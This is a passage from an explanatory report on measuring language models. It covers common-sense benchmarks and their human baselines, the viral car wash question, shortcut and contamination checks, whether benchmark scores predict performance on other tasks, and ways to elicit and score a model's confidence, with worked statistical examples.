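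The majority's opinion on each statement takes the place of an answer key. A person's consensus score is how often they agree with the majority, and their awareness score is how often they correctly predict what the majority thinks. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the two and take the square root to get a score they call commonsensicality. GPT-5, for example, had a consensus score of 71.9 percent and an awareness score of 79.6 percent, so its commonsensicality was 75.7 percent.

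A model can do well on one part and badly on the other. Twelve of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, so the statement lowered its consensus score and raised its awareness score.

The median person scored 79.4 percent. Nguyen and colleagues compared each model with each person on that person's 50 statements, and 25 of the 35 models ranked below the human median. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B from the French company Mistral, scored 82.3 percent and beat 64.5 percent of the people. Claude 3 Opus beat about a third of them. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but Flan-T5-XXL, a small Google model from 2022, scored 80.4 percent, above GPT-5. The scores did not correlate significantly with how often users preferred a model's answers in LMArena, a public site for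 side-by-side comparisons.

Nguyen and colleagues also scored the statements. Of 22 people, 19 agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 expected others to agree. A statement's consensus score is twice the distance between its agreement rate and 50 percent, which is 73 percent here. Its awareness score is the share of people who correctly predicted the majority opinion, which is 95 percent here. Its commonsensicality is the geometric mean of the two scores, or 83 percent.

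When Nguyen and colleagues split the people into random halves, the halves' scores for the same statements correlated at only 0.60. They then treated each model as a simulated population, taking a 70 percent probability of "yes" to mean that 70 percent of its members agreed. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the human scores was 0.43, and GPT-4o's was 0.13. Many models were almost certain of their answer even when people were divided.

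These results show that people disagree about many short statements, but they don't show that people disagree as much about everyday life. Nearly two in five of the statements come from news stories, political campaign emails or collections of aphorisms. One predicts that a particular politician will be an effective leader, and disagreement about that prediction is not evidence that adults disagree about whether ice melts in a hot pan. The study's breakdown supports this distinction, because factual statements scored 9.4 points higher than opinions, and statements about the physical world scored higher than social ones.

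The differences between people are also partly due to chance. A score based on 50 statements can easily be off by about 11 points in either direction, so some of the people whom Mixtral beat may have been given difficult statements. The model results are also dated, since the newest model in the study was GPT-5, from August 2025. Nguyen and colleagues told it to answer without giving any reasoning.

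They argue that a high score on an ordinary benchmark shows only that a model resembles the benchmark's designer. This goes too far for HellaSwag, where people match the answer key about 96 percent of the time, but it is a fair warning about Social IQA. A benchmark with one correct answer per question works where people agree, and its makers need to show that people do agree. They could publish the share of people who chose each answer and describe the people surveyed. Comparing a model with the full range of individual people's scores would also be more informative than comparing it with a single "human level".

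### How much nine people can tell

According to Tabbit, SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7 percent comes from nine people who each answered 25 randomly selected questions, for 225 answers in total. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way.

But answers from the same person are not independent, because some people are more careful than others. The calculation should therefore start from the nine individual scores. Suppose their standard deviation was 10 points, which is plausible because chance alone produces about 7 points on a 25-question test. The standard error is 10/√9, or 3.3 points. With so few people, a 95 percent interval extends about 2.3 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 76 to 91 percent.

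Claude Fable scored 81.9 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6 percent, both inside that interval. Nine people are too few to show whether either model differs from a typical adult. Epoch AI calls the baseline provisional. With the same spread of scores, reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 100 people.

The sample is also too small to check the answer key, since 225 answers is only about one for each of SimpleBench's 213 questions. A single answer that differs from the key doesn't show whether the person or the key is wrong.

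### The car wash question

A large sample has its own problems, as a question that spread on social media in February 2026 shows. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a test by Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Opper put the question to 53 models, and each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 were right. Over ten further runs, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. The test found 33 that were never right.

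Models sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason. In the single run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk".

Opper also had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent chose "drive". With so many people, the margin of error is less than 1 point, but the figure doesn't show why the others chose "walk". Respondents had only two buttons, so they couldn't answer that it depended, and according to Wunderlich they had no time to think.

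Wunderlich conflates two quantities in concluding that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, is about as reliable as the average human. GPT-5's score is how often one system was right when asked the same question repeatedly, whereas the human figure of 71.5 percent is the share of people who were right when each answered once. A person who realises that the car must be at the car wash would presumably give the same answer if asked again.

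The human result also shows why evaluators can't always settle an answer key by vote. If 71.5 percent of people say "drive", about one in seven random five-person panels will have a majority for "walk". A rule that four of the five must say "drive" would reject the question 44 percent of the time. Yet "drive" is clearly right, and a one-line explanation establishes that better than any vote. Votes matter more for questions like the one about Ash, where the only evidence is how people feel.

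Some people blamed the wording, according to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think it means*. They have a point, because people rarely ask whether to do something that can't work. "Walk or drive?" therefore implies that both are possible, and a listener might suppose that the car is already at the car wash. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026), which covers other short puzzles, reports that people and weaker models both had particular trouble with questions that invited reasonable inferences. An assistant could ask what the user means, but Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, thinks that would soon become annoying.

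Ambiguity doesn't explain the models' answers very well, though. In Opper's test, the models that answered wrongly praised short walks and fuel savings, and didn't suggest that the car was somewhere else. Claude Opus 4.5 even advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Jo raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0 to 85 percent over 20 trials without rewording the question, by telling the model to set out the situation and the task before answering. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100 percent when used alone, but to no more than 30 percent inside a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products. Still, the original wording was evidently clear enough for the models to find the answer once they considered the goal.

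*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most careful academic study, uses paired questions, which BrainBench lacks. To catch models that say "drive" only because it is the safe answer, it includes questions where the hidden requirement is gone, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Its benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch that is too heavy to carry into a lamp.

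Five people judged each version, choosing an action or answering "both", "depends" or "neither". Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the action, at most one abstained, and two further checkers confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. This left 100 of the 141 candidates. The raters chose the action suited to the hidden requirement 96.5 percent of the time when the requirement applied and 9.8 percent of the time when it didn't. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings determined which scenarios were kept.

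Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but it also acted as if the requirement applied in 18 percent of trials where it didn't. GPT-5.4 made the same error in 31 percent of such trials. Each model's score on the pairs is its accuracy when the requirement applied minus this error rate. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.88, scored higher than the raters, at 0.87. All ten models scored higher on the trick questions alone than on the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place on the trick questions to fourth on the pairs.

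Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models whose probabilities they could read directly. Six preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car made driving more likely at every distance, but it should have made these models prefer driving however short the trip. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six phrasings of the question. In Opper's test, where it had to write out a reason, the same model was right only once in ten runs. Its result on this question therefore depends heavily on whether evaluators use its probabilities or its written answer.

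In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of cases. Like BrainBench's results, this figure doesn't estimate everyday performance, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that a strong model had already failed. They also used language models to check that each rewritten request still contained its trap. The more useful result is that GLM-5.1 recognised the trap but carried out the request anyway in 44 percent of all cases.

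## Checking whether a common-sense score predicts other performance

A shop choosing a model for its refund agent might pick the one with the highest HellaSwag score. That makes sense only if the score reflects everyday knowledge that the agent will also use with customers. Even if the benchmark's answer key is perfect, a model can find the right option by a shortcut, or it can have the knowledge and fail to apply it in a different setting.

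### Hiding the question

One check for shortcuts is to hide the question and let the model choose from the answer options alone, as HellaSwag's makers did with SWAG. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) repeated this check on HellaSwag in *What the HellaSwag?*. They used eight small models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and two larger ones with 32 billion. On average, 68 percent of the models' choices stayed the same when the start of the scene was removed. The results were similar when "Lorem ipsum" filler text replaced it.

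The 68 percent figure overstates the problem, because a model can use the scene and still choose the option it would have picked without it. Accuracy is easier to interpret. When Qwen 2.5 32B was given all four endings and had to generate its choice, it scored 92 percent with the scene and 70 percent without it. Guessing gets 25 percent, so the model kept about two-thirds of its lead over guessing when the scene was removed. OLMo 2 32B depended more on the scene, and its accuracy fell from 86 to 50 percent without it.

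Contamination probably isn't the main reason, because the models also repeated their wrong answers. Llama 3.2 1B chose the same wrong ending both times on 26 percent of the questions. The endings themselves seem to reveal the answer. Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and it found at least one nonsensical wrong ending in 84.5 percent of them but a nonsensical right ending in only 1.5 percent. Length also matters. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72 percent when the right ending was the longest and 59 percent when a wrong one was.

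Claude also judged that 21 percent of the questions had another ending as good as the official answer. This is hard to reconcile with people's score of about 96 percent. Either Claude rated some wrong endings too highly, or people rely on some of the same cues as the models.

Chizhov and colleagues then removed questions with bad grammar, nonsense, doubtful answer keys or answer lengths that hinted at the correct choice. They also removed every question that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without seeing the scene. The remaining 1,525 questions, 15 percent of the original set, form GoldenSwag. The larger models scored higher on it than on HellaSwag, and the smaller ones scored lower. With the scene hidden, the smaller models did worse than guessing, largely because the filter had removed the questions they could answer that way. It would be fairer to test models that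 weren't used for the filtering.

### Rewording the questions and searching for contamination

A model that understands a common-sense question should also understand a reworded version of it. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded WinoGrande's public validation questions so that the blank always comes last. A reworded question might read, "Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so the one with less time to get ready for school was ____." Five language models drafted the new sentences. The researchers chose the best drafts, corrected 433 of them by hand and discarded 82 of the 1,267 original questions as faulty.

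All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the reworded questions, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama 2 70B fell from 78 to 70 percent, and the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 69 to 58 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent.

Memorised questions could explain such a drop, so the team searched the training data of two older model families for exact copies. They found 22 in the data for the first Llama models, mostly quoted in academic papers, but those models did not score significantly better on the 22 questions. They found none in Pythia's data, yet the largest Pythia model's score still fell from 63 to 52 percent. Memorising exact copies therefore can't be the main cause. However, the search misses reworded copies, and only the developer can run it on a model whose training data is secret.

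Memorisation probably matters more for the original Winograd schemas, because one large public training set contains 58 percent of them. Rewording a sample of 100 schemas lowered the ten models' scores by 18 to 32 points.

A change in the scoring method may also have contributed to the drop on WinoWhat. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues put each name in the blank and compared the probabilities of the words that followed, such as "had less time to get ready for school". Nothing follows the blank in the reworded sentences, so they compared the probabilities of the names instead. Comparing names favours common ones, whereas the original method compares the same words both times. The team acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of wording and scoring, and plans a version that rewords the sentences without moving the blank.

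### Criterion validity and rank correlation

A flawed test can still be useful, just as a bathroom scale that adds two kilos to everyone's weight still shows who is heaviest. To find out whether a benchmark's flaws matter, researchers examine its criterion validity, which is how well its scores predict performance on another important task.

Researchers usually use Spearman's rank correlation to check whether a common-sense score predicts other performance. It compares the order of the models on two tests. It is 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are five invented models, with their ranks in brackets.

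| Model | Common-sense test | Refund messages handled correctly | Maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% (1) | 80% (2) | 75% (1) |
| B | 88% (2) | 84% (1) | 70% (2) |
| C | 81% (3) | 71% (3) | 58% (3) |
| D | 74% (4) | 55% (5) | 35% (5) |
| E | 69% (5) | 62% (4) | 41% (4) |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Four of the five models move by one place between the common-sense test and the refund task, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

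That result looks encouraging for the shop, but it comes from only five models. If the refund ranking were random, the correlation would still be 0.8 or higher one time in 15.

### Separating common sense from general ability

A second problem is that the maths ranking in the table has a correlation of 0.9 with both the common-sense ranking and the refund ranking. Perhaps the better models are better at everything, and the common-sense test has no special connection with refunds.

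A partial correlation measures what remains of the link between two rankings after removing what each shares with a third. If x is the common-sense test, y the refund task and z the maths test, it is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

In the example, this gives (0.8 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about −0.05. Almost nothing remains of the apparently strong link, so the shop could have used the maths test instead.

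Real models behave much like the invented ones. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations from a public leaderboard in July 2026, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. These included tests of academic knowledge, coding, following instructions and simulated paid work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average rank correlation was 0.79. A correlation of about 0.8 between two tests is therefore ordinary for current models, and is weak evidence that the tests measure the same ability.

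General ability explains most of the variation in scores on the paid-work benchmarks, but not all of it. Zhu found that a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and that treating those scores as a mixture of three abilities raised this to 81 percent. The dominant ability also rose with release date, so Zhu advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time.

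*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that two benchmarks of the same ability should correlate strongly. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with benchmarks of other abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks and found that it often isn't true. For example, reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. In a subset of the benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

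### The Gevers and Daelemans study

The most direct test of whether common-sense scores predict anything else is by Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They ran 23 open models from six families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT) on four kinds of material:

- the original WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA;
- a repaired version of each, namely WinoWhat, GoldenSwag, a filtered Social IQA and a reworded Physical IQA;
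- three control benchmarks for general ability, which test grammar, graduate-level science, and mathematics and logic;
- eight further tasks that require a model to work out something the text leaves unstated.

Repairing the benchmarks did not make them better predictors. Three of the four repaired sets ranked the models much as the originals did, so they added little information. The fourth, WinoWhat, changed the ranking and was much worse than WinoGrande, the original, at predicting False Beliefs, a task that asks about people who are mistaken about something. WinoGrande's correlation with that task was 0.883, and WinoWhat's was 0.351.

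Noise probably explains part of why WinoGrande was a better predictor than WinoWhat, so WinoGrande's shortcuts may not account for all of the difference. In the 2025 study, eight of the 23 models scored only 52 to 58 percent on WinoWhat, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Differences within that range are weak evidence of which model is better. The same eight models ranged from 54 to 69 percent on the original WinoGrande.

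Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether a benchmark can identify the best models for a task. They compared the top three models on each benchmark with the top three on each task, dividing the number of models on both lists by the number on either. If the lists share one model, the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. WinoGrande had the highest average overlap, 0.25, and HellaSwag had 0.10. Two random rankings of 23 models would average about 0.08, so HellaSwag was barely better than chance at finding the best three. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places on average, compared with nearly eight for random rankings.

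To control for general ability, Gevers and Daelemans calculated partial correlations that removed the influence of model size, model family and the control benchmarks. Eight benchmarks and eight tasks make 64 pairs, so a few would look significant by chance. The researchers therefore applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings, and no correlation was significant after it.

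With only 23 models and so much to control for, the study could have detected only very strong links, so it doesn't prove that common-sense scores add nothing. Some of the estimated links remained large, especially between HellaSwag and TRIP, a task about whether the physical events in a story are plausible.

A separate analysis gave a more favourable result. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a statistical model to five of the families and used it to predict each task score in the sixth, repeating this until every family had been left out once. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every model the average score, and negative for worse predictions. The table shows the best R² for predictions whose inputs included common-sense scores. The second measure, macro-F1, gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

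| Task | Items | What the model has to work out | R² for accuracy | R² for macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 192 | What a mistaken person believes | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TRIP | 100 | Whether physical events are plausible | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Presupposition | 201 | What a sentence takes for granted | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Implicature | 121 | What a speaker hints at | not positive | positive |
| Indirect Requests | 64 | Whether a remark is really a request | not positive | positive |
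| TimeDial | 60 | Which time fits a conversation | positive | not used |
| SARC7 | 100 | What kind of sarcasm someone is using | negative | negative |
| CEI | 31 | What a speaker feels | negative | negative |

Adding common-sense scores greatly improved predictions of accuracy on False Beliefs, where model size and the control benchmarks alone gave an R² of about −0.28. For TRIP, adding the scores raised R² from 0.04 to 0.45. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that performance on these two tasks is easier to predict because the tasks resemble the benchmarks, in that the model picks the option that fits someone's beliefs or a series of physical changes.

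The gain may also come from a weakness in the controls. Small models from 2022 probably do little better than guess on graduate-level science and university mathematics, so their scores on these tests are a poor measure of their general ability. HellaSwag and Physical IQA are easier and separate weak models better. Common-sense scores could therefore improve the predictions just by measuring general ability more accurately. Easier control benchmarks would help settle this.

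Overall, the benchmarks correlated less with tasks on their own subject than with other tasks. If Social IQA measured a distinct social ability, it should have predicted social tasks better than others, and Physical IQA should have done the same for physical tasks. Physical and event-related tasks came closest to this pattern. On Implicature, several correlations were negative, so models with higher common-sense scores tended to do worse.

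### Which conclusions apply to the models of late 2026

The models in the study had 1 to 72 billion parameters and came out between 2022 and 2024. The correlations, such as 0.883 for WinoGrande and False Beliefs, may not apply to today's leading models. Leading models have saturated HellaSwag since GPT-4, so their ranking on it now depends on small differences and errors in the answer key, and can't predict much.

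Gevers and Daelemans scored models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, which let them treat all tasks alike. Scoring written answers instead can give a very different result, as it did for GPT-OSS-120B on the car wash question, so it could also change which tasks common-sense scores predict.

Small task sets also make the negative results less certain. With 31 items, a CEI score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it would be hard to predict even with an excellent benchmark. Small task sets can't explain all the failures, though, since SARC7 has as many items as TRIP.

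Two conclusions are more likely to hold. Zhu's results from July 2026 confirm that general ability still accounts for most of the agreement between benchmarks, so any claim about common sense in particular needs to control for it. A repair that leaves the ranking of models unchanged can't improve a prediction based on that ranking, however new the models are, though it may make the individual scores more accurate.

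Gevers and Daelemans did not test newer benchmarks such as SimpleBench or CORE-100, so we don't yet know whether those predict more. The eight tasks are themselves research datasets, so a score that predicts performance on them may not predict how a refund agent will treat customers.

### How often benchmark makers provide evidence

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability a test is supposed to measure. Shortcut tests and criterion validity are both relevant to it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how benchmark makers deal with it. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected and coded 445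 benchmark papers.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |

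A definition doesn't always settle what a benchmark should contain. Of the papers that gave a definition, 47.8 percent defined a concept that researchers disagree about, as they do about common sense.

The 53.4 percent figure is generous because Bean and colleagues counted papers that offered an argument without data, such as a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they reached only moderate agreement (average kappa 0.52). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

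Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of eight recommendations, including testing for contamination, analysing errors and reporting uncertainty. One recommendation is to separately test any background knowledge a task requires, which is especially useful for measuring common sense. Such a test would show whether a refund agent that demands the missing kettle back lacks the knowledge or fails to apply it.

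Checks on predictive value need not be expensive. Gevers and Daelemans spent 65 dollars on running all 23 models.

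## Eliciting and scoring a system's confidence

A shop can use a refund agent that makes mistakes if the shop knows which decisions to check. To find them, it needs an estimate of how likely each decision is to be right, called a confidence figure. Researchers look for two properties in these figures. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of decisions that are right, so a well-calibrated agent is right on about 70 percent of the decisions it makes with 70 percent confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones.

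### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

Suppose two agents each handle ten refund requests and get seven right. Agent A reports 70 percent confidence every time. Agent B reports 95 percent on its seven right decisions and 60 percent on its three wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

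ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and 0 is the best possible score. All of Agent A's answers are in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 70 percent, so its ECE is 0. Agent B's ECE is 0.7 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.60|, or 0.215.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

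Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c_i − z_i)²

The Brier score is the mean of (c_i − z_i)² over all answers, where c_i is the confidence in answer i, and z_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Agent A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Agent B scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.6², or about 0.11.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

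AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. All of Agent A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random confidence. Agent B orders every pair correctly and scores 1.

| | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
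| Agent A | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 70% | 0.215 | 0.11 | 1 |

Agent B is far more useful for deciding what to check. If the shop's staff have time to check three decisions, they can choose the three with the lowest confidence and catch every mistake. With Agent A they have to pick at random, and will catch 0.9 mistakes on average. Judged by ECE alone, Agent A would look better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness of ECE.

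Agent B's figures are still misleading if the staff take them literally, since "60 percent" means a decision is probably right. But if the pattern holds over many more requests, the shop can learn to read 60 percent as "almost certainly wrong". This kind of correction wouldn't help with Agent A, because it gives the same figure to right and wrong decisions.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If one bin covered everything from 50 to 100 percent, Agent B's ECE would fall to 0.145 without any change in its answers. The Brier score needs no bins and reflects both calibration and discrimination. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier score for stating confidence c is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when c equals p, so the score rewards stating confidence honestly. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

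### Four ways to get a confidence figure

Evaluators can read confidence from a model's probabilities, ask it for a percentage, compare its answers when the same question is repeated, or train a classifier on its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text).

| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Token probabilities | Almost nothing, or one short extra query |
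| Stated percentage | Chat only | A few extra words |
| Agreement among samples | Chat only | Around ten answers instead of one, plus comparisons between them |
| Classifier on activations | The model's internals, and a training set of answers marked right or wrong | Almost nothing after training |

Research on language models' confidence usually starts with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic. The team gave multiple-choice questions to models with up to 52 billion parameters and measured the probability they assigned to each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, but replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the models chose it too rarely.

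Open-ended questions have no lettered options to compare, so the team let the model answer, showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model assigns to "true" is called P(True). P(True) was better calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and for short answers it worked better if the model also saw several of its own attempts at the question. Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own answers as plausible.

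Further training can distort these probabilities. Models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless looked badly overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, to 2.5. At that setting, a split of 99 to 1 between two options becomes about 86 to 14, with their order unchanged.

Averaging the probabilities of the words in an answer takes less computation than P(True), but it works poorly for models that reason before answering. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the words look almost certain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), this method had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its AUROC of 0.72 was still the highest of the methods compared,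 so the probabilities helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even though they were poorly calibrated.

A stated percentage is the easiest measure of a system's confidence to get, and often the crudest. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the three most frequent values made up between 78 and 92 percent of the responses. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative figures. Stated confidence also tends to be high. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per maths question from three small open models, fewer than 5 percent of the answers had a stated confidence below one half. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that, at least for the models and task it covers, stated confidence is little more than a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible.

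Repeated sampling works on the idea that a model which is guessing will give different answers each time. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" look different but mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Use a language model to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
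3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

Suppose the shop asks how long customers have to report a missing parcel. If all ten answers mean 30 days, the semantic entropy is 0, even if the wording varies. If seven mean 30 days and three mean 14, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten give different periods, it is 2.30. This simple version needs only the model's answers, while a more exact one also weights them by their probabilities.

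Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The models were small and medium-sized, such as LLaMA 2. Farquhar and colleagues note that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the ranking may differ for today's leading models.

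The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer. More seriously, sampling can't detect an error the model makes every time. Most of the models in Opper's car wash test were wrong in all ten runs, so their semantic entropy would have been 0.

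A probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's activations, can detect some consistent errors. According to *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), it is usually a single linear layer trained to predict whether the model's answer is right. The training set has to include questions on which the model is uncertain. If the model has memorised the answers or all the questions are easy for it, the probe has no examples of uncertainty to learn from.

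*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares probes with methods that use only the output, including P(True) and semantic entropy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the output methods scored between 0.44 and 0.64, close to chance, while probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. On ordinary questions the probes' advantage largely disappeared. The gap on TruthfulQA makes sense because a model that has learned a misconception assigns a high probability to it.

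Part of the probes' apparent advantage may come from badly scaled output probabilities. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), correcting the output distribution removes most of this advantage, leaving a gain of 0.008 to 0.076 in the area under the curve. For code, though, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) finds that probes match correctness better than recalibrated output probabilities do. Probes can also work before the model starts answering, although *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that the signal becomes harder to read when a model reasons at length.

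Probes and similar classifiers often do worse on new subjects. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model with an added output layer to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. After training only on trivia, its AUROC was 0.864 on trivia but 0.606 on completing story passages. It could tell easy sums from hard ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but the probabilities it gave were wrong. Its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training that included arithmetic.

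### What the 2026 survey found

Liu, Gani and colleagues surveyed this research in *Metacognition in LLMs* (July 2026) and concluded that models' discrimination is generally weak to moderate. Most studies find overconfidence, but one found models underconfident on a coaching task. Some commercial models discriminated better than people on particular tasks, such as predicting American football results, but these experiments often had fewer than 50 examples. People adjusted their confidence after seeing how well they had done, while the models struggled to.

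The survey also criticises the usual scores, such as AUROC, which partly reflects how good a system is at the task itself. Some researchers therefore use the M-ratio from psychology, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. d′ measures how well a system distinguishes right options from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence figures if confidence made full use of the information behind the answers. A ratio of 1 means that confidence used all of that information, and 0.7 means that it is less informative than it could be. In one study the survey describes, AUROC and the M-ratio ranked models in exactly opposite orders. However, the M-ratio is hard to apply to open-ended answers, so it can't replace AUROC everywhere.

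The method of obtaining confidence also seems to matter. The survey reports M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 for confidence based on token probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence. The figures come from different models and questions, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used a simpler test that also works for commercial models. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. The table shows how often three models from late 2025 answered yes, calculated from the paper's percentages.

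| Model | Trivia accuracy | Said yes when its answer was right | Said yes when its answer was wrong | Type 2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 95.3% | 76.8% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 84.4% | 52.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97.0% | 88.4% | 0.68 |

The last column is the difference between the two "yes" rates after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. Park and colleagues describe 0.5 as low and 1.0 as moderate. Gemini 3 Flash's yes or no matched whether its answer was correct 90.7 percent of the time, the best of the three, but always saying yes would have matched 92.7 percent of the time. When its trivia answer was wrong, it still said it knew the answer almost nine times out of ten.

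### Training models to state better confidence

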